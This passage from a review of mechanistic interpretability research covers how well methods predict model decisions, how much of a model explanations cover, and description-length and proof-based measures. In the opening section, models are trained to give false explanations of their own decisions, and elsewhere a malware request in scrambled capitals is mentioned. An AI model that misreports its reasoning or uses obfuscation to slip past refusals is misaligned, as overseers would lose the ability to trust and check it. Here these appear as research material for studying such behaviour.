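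Zhong and colleagues also varied what the copies said about themselves. Some had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. This matters because an interpretability method may appear to reveal something that a researcher could have learned by asking. The percentages of decisions that the forecasters predicted correctly were:

| Information available | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
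|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Decisions and a search of possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the copy worked best when the copy's answers were true. When they were not, RelP, which traces an answer back to the inputs that influenced it, helped most. Zhong and colleagues found that RelP's scores reflected whether a piece of information affected the decision. The scores from most of the other methods mainly reflected which piece of information it was, whether or not the rule used it.

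The forecaster in the last row had no access to internals, but it knew the general form of the rules and searched for those that fitted the ten decisions. It almost matched RelP on copies that gave false explanations. Some of RelP's advantage over the plain forecaster might therefore disappear if the plain forecaster reasoned better about the same evidence.

*Pando* does not meet the third requirement, because the 90 test cases are of the same kind as the ten examples. The hidden rules are also much simpler than most of what a language model learns. Zhong and colleagues reasonably argue that this simplicity makes the poor results more worrying, since a method that fails on simple rules is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

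In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) proposed a competition that puts more emphasis on unfamiliar inputs. Entrants get a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the organisers change the problem in specified ways. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems. In early trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its internal activity was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on its confidence during reasoning was right 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The organisers plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026.

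Entrants may use any signal, including the model's output probabilities, so the winning method may predict well without explaining anything. If a team claims that its method has found the mechanism behind the model's success, the team should also predict what will happen when that mechanism is changed, and test that prediction on both the original and the altered problems.

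## How much of a whole model do present explanations cover?

Most of the explanations discussed so far concern tasks that researchers picked, such as choosing between "Mary" and "John", which are a tiny part of what a language model does. To measure how much of the whole model an explanation covers, researchers have to test it on ordinary text. No explanation yet covers a whole language model in any detail. Some cover one part of a model over all kinds of text, some cover many behaviours one prompt at a time, and some cover models that researchers trained specially to be easy to explain.

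### Measuring coverage over ordinary text

The usual method is to replace part of a model with the explained version of it, run the result on a large sample of text, and see how much worse its predictions get. The measure is the loss, here the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The share of loss recovered is:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − replaced loss) / (ablated loss − full loss)

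This is the formula for faithfulness with loss as the score. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0, ablating the part raises it to 10.0, and replacing the part with its explained version gives 3.35. The explained version removes 6.65 of the 7.0 points added by ablation, or 95 per cent.

That is further from perfect than it sounds. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token. It rises from 20.1 to 28.5, a factor of 1.42. Developers use a great deal of computing power to get much smaller improvements.

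The percentage also depends on how much damage the ablation does. If the researchers had ablated the same part in a less damaging way, such as with averages instead of zeros, the ablated loss might have been 5.0. The same explained version would then recover only 82.5 per cent, although its predictions would be just as good.

An average over ordinary text can also hide a complete failure on something rare. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 10,000, and the explained version adds 5 points of loss to each of those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, which lowers the share recovered by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone monitoring a model for rare but dangerous behaviour could learn very little from the share recovered.

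Loss recovered measures how well the replacement works, not how well anyone understands it. A sparse autoencoder with millions of features might recover 95 per cent of the loss before a researcher has looked at any of them. Training it to use fewer features at a time usually makes the features easier to interpret but the replacement less accurate, so an autoencoder with a higher score may even be harder to understand.

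### One head over all text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one attention head of GPT-2 small over OpenWebText, a copy of the kind of web text the model was trained on. It is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, whose purpose Wang and colleagues could only guess at. McDougall and colleagues' explanation has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
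2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

The head's weights fit this account. The researchers calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a particular token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token.

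To measure coverage, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only to the extent that this output lowered those tokens' own logits. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect on the logits:

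share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head ablated)

The explanation covered 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Measuring the change in predictions instead of the loss is sensible because a head that helps on some tokens and hurts on others could have almost no effect on the average loss. When the researchers restricted only where the head gets its information, the share was 95.2 per cent. When they restricted only what it writes, the share was 81.1 per cent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore seems to come from output that does something other than lower the logits of the attended tokens.

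The test is somewhat generous because it leaves the head's actual attention in place for the tokens it keeps. An explanation that also had to predict how strongly the head attends would probably score lower. McDougall and colleagues say they do not explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses copying.

Still, this account combines breadth and depth unusually well. It also explains the negative heads that earlier researchers had found on several narrow tasks, and it partly explains why the model recovers from ablation. If researchers ablate the three name movers in the indirect-object circuit, the model no longer has a confident prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering the logit for "Mary". This accounts for 39 per cent of the recovery. But the head is only one of the model's 144, and the explanation does not cover how earlier components predict "love".

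### Many behaviours, one prompt at a time

Another approach is to build a model that is easier to study. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) uses transcoders, which approximate MLP blocks with wider ones in which only a few units are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a cross-layer version for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Each feature in this version takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP block.

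Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest tokens and the original's mistakes.

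A replacement that is wrong half the time doesn't reliably show how the original works, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every layer, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The local replacement then matches the original exactly, but only because the researchers have supplied whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

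The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, whose connections show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The added differences appear as error nodes, which affect later features but whose own causes the graph doesn't show. In one example, the researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. When they instead replaced each layer separately with an ordinary transcoder, they could trace only 37 per cent on the same prompt. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused.

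The graphs have too many connections to read, so researchers remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then group the remaining features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the parts they consider interesting, which is the version people read. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features, such as those that detect a mathematics problem.

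Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to many behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude uses an intermediate representation of the state, because the test changed the original model and not the replacement.

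Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough, they chose the prompts themselves, and they don't give a criterion for success. It also doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of what Claude does. The published cases are all successes, and they say that even in these, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, in about half the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word before Claude began the line ending in that word. In the other half, either Claude didn't plan ahead or the transcoder had no features for the planned word.

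The lack of an explanation for attention is a larger gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The method therefore barely captures induction heads, which are perhaps the best-understood components in the field. It also fails on many multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it determined which option was correct.

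The graph may also be wrong about the computation it does show. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of interventions in the local replacement model with their effects in the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network in which a cross-layer transcoder replaced a computation with several steps with a sum of one-step computations, which kept the output the same but lost the intermediate steps. The usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this, because skipping the steps may take fewer features.

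Studying one prompt at a time also makes it hard to reach general conclusions. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs may therefore show different features for the same mechanism. Addition was an exception, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see how the features combined across all of them. Even there, they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, which nobody can check against every possible input, are probably less reliable.

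### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to be easier to explain, instead of trying to explain an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could have only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

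They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted Python equally well. Ablating the circuits while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

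The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early MLP block contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the other 32 do something else.

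A circuit for closing lists led to more surprising predictions. The model must close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But after 20 tokens the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.1, and the model should close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary models of similar ability made errors on long lists too, which suggests that the mechanism is not unique to sparse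 models.

This is about as deep as any explanation of a language model gets, but it is narrow. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, in full or in part, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The 20 tasks cover only a tiny part of writing Python, and some neurons with a clear role in a task responded to other things elsewhere in the training text.

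Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models had a better tradeoff between ability and circuit size, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing, ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, placed before every attention and MLP block, that translate each model's activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in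 a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that the bridges can translate, but not yet that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

### Circuits of neurons

Replacement models and sparse models would be less necessary if the neurons of ordinary models were easier to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons often used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then ranked the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, and the circuits became about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

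About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness on sentences where Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Ablating the same neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP uses a simplified version of the model to estimate how much each neuron matters, but the researchers tested the circuits on the original model, so there were no error nodes to account for.

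They also traced Llama's answer to the question about Dallas and found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with particularly clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening the groups changed Llama's top answer in the expected ways for five of the six. Weakening "Texas", for instance, made Llama name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made Llama name the state instead of its capital on more than half of a set of 50 such questions.

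Finding the same steps in a different model, with different units, makes the two-step explanation more convincing. But the two models agree partly because the researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, already knowing which groups to look for. The other 234 neurons also contributed to the answer, and the diagram doesn't show how.

Ameisen and colleagues reported that their transcoder features did much better than neurons, but they selected the neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair because it changes the selection method as well as the units. The objection seems right, since a very active neuron may have little effect on the answer. But neuron circuits are not necessarily easier to understand. When connections were selected as well as neurons, keeping 80 per cent faithfulness took about 100,000 connections. A neuron circuit for one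 prompt may also reveal little about the next, since Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred across a task's prompts.

### A workspace shared by many tasks

The broadest recent claim concerns a kind of representation rather than a circuit. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and this is the only part people can report and reason with. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has something similar. They make no claim about whether Claude has experiences.

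They looked for internal activity that disposes the model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would change the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position and all later ones.
2. Average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for that layer.
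3. For any new prompt, multiply the activity h at that layer by J, and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does at its last layer.

Averaging matters because a piece of activity might lead to a word in one context without generally representing it. The highest-scoring words roughly indicate which concepts are active in the model. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, although neither word appeared in the output.

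Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the patterns that such small combinations can form. The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity at any layer.

To test whether this small part has a special role, they asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another, for example "soccer" for "rugby". They did this in three ways, two of which used the model's representation of the concept when someone asks about it. They divided that representation into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. All the changes were the same size:

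| What the researchers swapped | New choice among Claude's top five answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The words' directions from the Jacobian lens | 88 |
| The part of the representation inside the J-space | 59 |
| The remainder | 5 |

When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the researchers had defined the J-space by its effect on what the model says. Other tests depend less on that definition. Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing the J-space left Claude able to write fluently and understand its input, but made complicated reasoning much harder. They also made the bold prediction that, if the model reasons with things it is disposed to say, training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. The model behaved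 better after this training, and ablating the new ethical concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with one of the researchers. They say the study changed partly in response to their questions, so the claim has had some outside scrutiny, although the commentary is not a replication.

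Much of what the model does happens outside the J-space. For instance, "past" never appeared in the lens while Claude continued a passage in the past tense, but it did when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model must have represented the tense in both cases, so it can use grammatical information that is not in the J-space. The lens gives mostly meaningless words in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. In its basic form, it also misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

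Even inside the J-space, the explanation is broad but fairly shallow. It identifies which concepts are available for many tasks and shows that changing them changes the answer. It doesn't identify the heads and neurons that put "nine" there or turned it into "seven", as a circuit for the calculation would have to.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The studies report several percentages that might seem to answer the same question, but each is a share of something different:

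| Explanation | Reported figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | 76.9% | One head's direct effect on predictions over web text |
| Replacement for the 18-layer model | 50% | Matching next tokens on selected prompts |
| Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts on which researchers felt they had learned something |
| Neuron circuit for verbs | Nearly 100% | The model's preference for the right verb in four sentence patterns |
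| J-space | At most 10% | Variance in internal activity |

Activity with little variance can have a large effect on the output, as the swaps showed, so the J-space's 10 per cent doesn't mean that it matters less than the single head with 76.9 per cent. The explanation for verbs, at nearly 100 per cent, covers far less of the model than the 18-layer replacement, at 50 per cent, but the replacement contains millions of features whose roles nobody has checked.

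A more informative test would replace the parts of a model with people's actual descriptions of them and measure the loss over ordinary text. Nanda and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced most of the neurons in a small modular addition network with formulas. McDougall and colleagues came fairly close for one head, but they kept the head's own attention. None of the studies in the table does this for a whole language model, and the result would probably be much lower than most of the percentages above.

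## Can breadth and depth be measured on one scale?

Explanations can in principle be compared by description length, the number of bits needed to write them down, even when percentages can't be compared because they measure different things. If two explanations reproduce a behaviour equally accurately, the shorter one is better by this standard. A broad explanation can save bits by describing a shared part once instead of once per task. A deep explanation needs more bits, which are justified only if they make it more accurate.

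### Length and accuracy

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this idea to networks as follows:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are the changes a reader would have to make to the explanation's predictions to get the model's real behaviour. A less accurate explanation needs more of them.

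Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out some lengths for sparse autoencoders. To describe the model's activity at one token, someone has to say which features are active and how strongly. If L features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the length is at most about

L × (B + log₂ D)

For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each feature's strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, but their formula gives about 2,006, apparently because they multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. The autoencoder has the shortest description with either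 figure, but it is the least accurate of the three.

These figures leave out the dictionary, which contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at the same precision. With the dictionary included, the autoencoder uses fewer bits than the raw numbers only after roughly 34,000 tokens of text. With enough text, the length of the dictionary becomes negligible. The same is true of any explanation, because a researcher writes it once but needs corrections for every prompt. Minimising the total length over unlimited prompts would therefore mean choosing the more accurate explanation, however long it was.

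Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum accuracy and looking for the shortest explanation that reaches it. Suppose four explanations have these lengths and accuracies: 300 bits and 0.70, 500 bits and 0.85, 650 bits and 0.80, and 2,000 bits and 0.97. The 500-bit explanation is better than the 650-bit one because it is both shorter and more accurate. The other three form a frontier, along which greater accuracy requires greater length. Description length can be used to choose among them only after someone decides how much accuracy is needed.

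Description length can still be a sensible guide to when a special case should be treated separately. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, and a researcher considers adding a third feature to replace both on tokens where they occur together. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1 per cent of tokens, and adding the feature raises the average description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If they occur together on 9 per cent, adding it lowers the length to 0.598 bits. The usual preference for few active features would favour adding the third feature in both cases.

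Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that had the same error on images of handwritten digits. Those with very few active features mostly memorised whole digits, and those with very many used small fragments. The shortest description used pen strokes that could occur in several digits. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to a network's weights instead of its activity.

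### The bits in a shared circuit

Merullo and colleagues' comparison of the indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits in GPT-2 medium is a simple example. Of the model's 384 attention heads, 25 belong to both circuits, four only to the indirect-object circuit and three only to the Colored Objects circuit. Specifying one of the 384 heads takes log₂ 384, or about 8.58 bits.

Separate lists for the two tasks contain 29 and 28 names. A combined list contains 32 names, each with a label that says whether the head belongs to the first circuit, the second or both. A label with three possible values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The lengths are:

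two lists: 57 × 8.58 ≈ 489 bits

one list: 32 × (8.58 + 1.58) ≈ 325 bits

Both versions assign the same heads to each task, so they are equally accurate, but the combined list is a third shorter. It would be shorter whenever the circuits shared at least six of the 32 heads. If they shared none, the labels would make the combined list longer, which is a reasonable answer to the conjunction problem.

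However, this calculation omits the cost of saying what each head does. Suppose that describing one role takes 100 bits. If a shared head does the same work in both tasks, one description is enough. If it does different work, it needs two:

| Explanation | Names and labels | Roles | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate lists | 489 | 5,700 | 6,189 |
| One list, same work in both tasks | 325 | 3,200 | 3,525 |
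| One list, different work in each task | 325 | 5,700 | 6,025 |

Sharing saves 43 per cent in one case and less than 3 per cent in the other, although the heads are the same. Most of the benefit therefore depends on evidence about roles, which an overlap figure can't provide. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how overlap can mislead. In models with fewer nonzero weights, circuits for different versions of a task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, to a similar extent. The models may have been using the same polysemantic neurons for several separate algorithms.

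Counting only names would also give useless explanations good scores. "The whole network" takes almost no bits to name and reproduces every behaviour perfectly. The addition circuit that Li and Subramani found in Gemma 2 2B comes close, with 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no heads. Its blocks can be specified by naming the two that are missing, which takes about 8.3 bits, less than naming a single head in GPT-2 medium. Nearly all the bits in a real explanation would be used to describe what the 24 blocks do. Merullo and colleagues' circuits leave out the MLP blocks, so a full description of either task would be much longer than any total in the table.

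The count of 32 heads is somewhat arbitrary. Merullo and colleagues included the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of their search, and they say they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures length and accuracy by using an explanation to construct a proof, which requires more than a list of parts. The proof shows that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. It consists of a calculation of that minimum from the model's weights and a general argument that the true accuracy can't be lower. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

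A proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, must assume that the unexplained parts of the model take their worst possible values. A good explanation shortens the proof by ruling out cases that would otherwise need checking, and tightens it by leaving less to worst-case assumptions.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP block. The head does two things:

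1. It attends much more to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 3, 10, 9 and 2, the head gives about 77 per cent of its attention to the 10 and nearly all the rest to the 9.
2. It copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to the attention, so the 10 gets the highest logit.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences and needs no explanation of how the model works. A shorter proof treats the attention, the copying, and the direct path that bypasses the head separately, so it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, to cover 50, 12, 31, 8, it checks sequences made from 50, 8 and 12 and sequences made from 50, 8 and 31. If the model is right on all of those, it must also be right on the original sequence.

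A still shorter proof uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It groups all the numbers that are well below the largest and assumes the worst about what the head copies from them. The average results were:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31 |
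| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Group the small numbers, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9 |

The first three proofs form a frontier, since each shorter proof guarantees less accuracy. Splitting the model into its paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers it by a further 25 points.

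The averaging trick in the last row addresses a common reason that proofs guarantee less than they could. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 on some inputs and 10 and 0 on the others. The score is always 10, but a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Moving the predictable variation from one part into the other before finding the minimums raises the guarantee to 10. Researchers can do this only if they know how the parts vary, so the trick is a fairly direct example of understanding improving a proof.

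The guarantees also reflected how well the explanation fitted each model. Some proofs simplified the attention to a single pattern based on size. For a given length, these proofs usually gave tighter guarantees for models whose attention was closer to that pattern.

But more understanding did not always produce a better score. One proof used a simpler description of the attention and left about half as many quantities unexplained as the 70.2 per cent proof, but it guaranteed only 67.5 per cent and took about twice as many operations.

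### The difficulty of scaling

Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small errors as the main obstacle. When they separately simplified each matrix used to compute attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error at each layer by

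error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound reaches 102.3 after ten layers, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

That study also outlines a general way to construct proofs, which researchers have had to write by hand, from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The guarantee is still vacuous for a whole model, meaning that it rules nothing out, but not for a single MLP layer. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average 30 per cent of the combined size of the features' inputs to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60 per cent with almost no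 loss of reconstruction accuracy. Raising it further made the reconstruction worse, so there is a frontier here too.

Automatic verifiers are programs that prove limits on what a network can output. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used them in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to search small image classifiers for circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the model's under every small change to an image. For handwritten digits, an ordinary search based on sample images took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19 per cent of them passed this test. The provable circuits had about 16 neurons and took ten minutes each. The guarantee added only about three neurons, and the comparison shows that relying on samples can badly overstate the accuracy of a short explanation.

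Hadad and colleagues also show that a search can stop too early. In one of their toy circuits, three components together give the right answer, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But removing two particular components at once leaves a single component that works on its own. A search that removes only one component at a time would never find this smaller circuit.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to language models, but only one layer at a time. They proved limits on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can depart from GPT-2's original layers when words are replaced with synonyms. The limits were much looser in later layers. Adversarial attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's overestimation does not fully explain the looser limits. Retraining one autoencoder using the verifier cut its proven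 maximum error by about 90 per cent and its active features by 81 per cent, to an average of 13.9, making the description both more reliable and shorter.

Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest when the wording changed. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. None of these studies has produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

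### Choosing a vocabulary

The length of even a perfect proof or circuit depends on the language used to describe it. The lists of heads above record an order, which is irrelevant. A code that identifies only the set of heads needs about 286 bits for the two separate circuits and 182 for the combined one, excluding a few bits for their sizes. This reduces the saving from 164 bits to 104. The combined version is shorter under both codes, but when two descriptions are closer in length, the choice of code could easily change which one is shorter.

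Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Counting things is especially unreliable because an attention head and a single neuron each count as one.

How easily a person can understand the units is the hardest part to measure. Gauderis and colleagues divide an explanation's length into the length needed to describe the parts and their connections, which a computer can calculate, and the length needed to relate the parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader. A new set of units may reduce the first length but increase the second by more. One solution is a code that gives shorter descriptions to units people find easier to understand. But someone still has to find out which units those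 are, and the answer may differ between a researcher and an auditor. Researchers should at least choose the code before comparing explanations and check whether a reasonable alternative would change the ranking.

### Weighting the tasks

Combining accuracy on several tasks into a single figure requires a weight for each task. Suppose two explanations are equally long. One has an accuracy of 0.95 on indirect objects and 0.55 on addition, and the other has 0.80 on both. With equal weights, the averages are 0.75 and 0.80, so the more even explanation scores higher. If indirect objects get 80 per cent of the weight, the averages are 0.87 and 0.80, and the specialised explanation scores higher.

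Weighting tasks by how often they occur in ordinary text is less neutral than it seems, because it gives almost no weight to rare behaviour, even when that behaviour is dangerous. The weights have to depend on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formulas for unification and co-explanation also require this choice, since their results depend on which observations someone includes. Reporting a separate frontier for each task is therefore more informative than combining them all into one.

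### Short explanations that are false

The shortest accurate description of a behaviour may not describe the mechanism at all. "Add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" reproduces nearly every answer of Nanda and colleagues' network. This rule is far shorter than their explanation in terms of sines and cosines, but it doesn't describe anything that happens inside the network.

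The problem remains when only circuits are compared. In GPT-2 small, naming the 13 heads of Wang and colleagues' simpler indirect-object circuit takes about 93 bits, and naming the 26 heads of the full circuit takes about 186. The simpler circuit is both shorter to describe and more accurate, in that its score was closer to the model's, but it did worse on most of the completeness tests.

Accuracy therefore has to cover the effects of interventions as well as ordinary answers. Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct, within a chosen tolerance, what each part of the network it covers does. This requirement excludes the one-line rule for addition. It would also make most current explanations look much less accurate, which is probably fair.

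Compact proofs offer some protection because the calculation uses the model's actual weights. If the explanation behind a proof is wrong, the guarantee is still true but probably loose. This happened with the small networks that learned to combine reorderings, where proofs based on the earlier explanations alone guaranteed nothing useful. But a tight guarantee doesn't by itself show understanding, since checking every input gives the tightest guarantee and requires no explanation. Explaining a model's mistakes also doesn't raise the accuracy that a proof can guarantee. Researchers who want to explain the mistakes would need to prove something else, such as how often the explanation and the model give the same answer.

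## Which kind of explanation serves which use?

Researchers disagree about what mechanistic explanations are for, and therefore about how accurate they must be and which behaviours they should cover.

### What should interpretability aim at?

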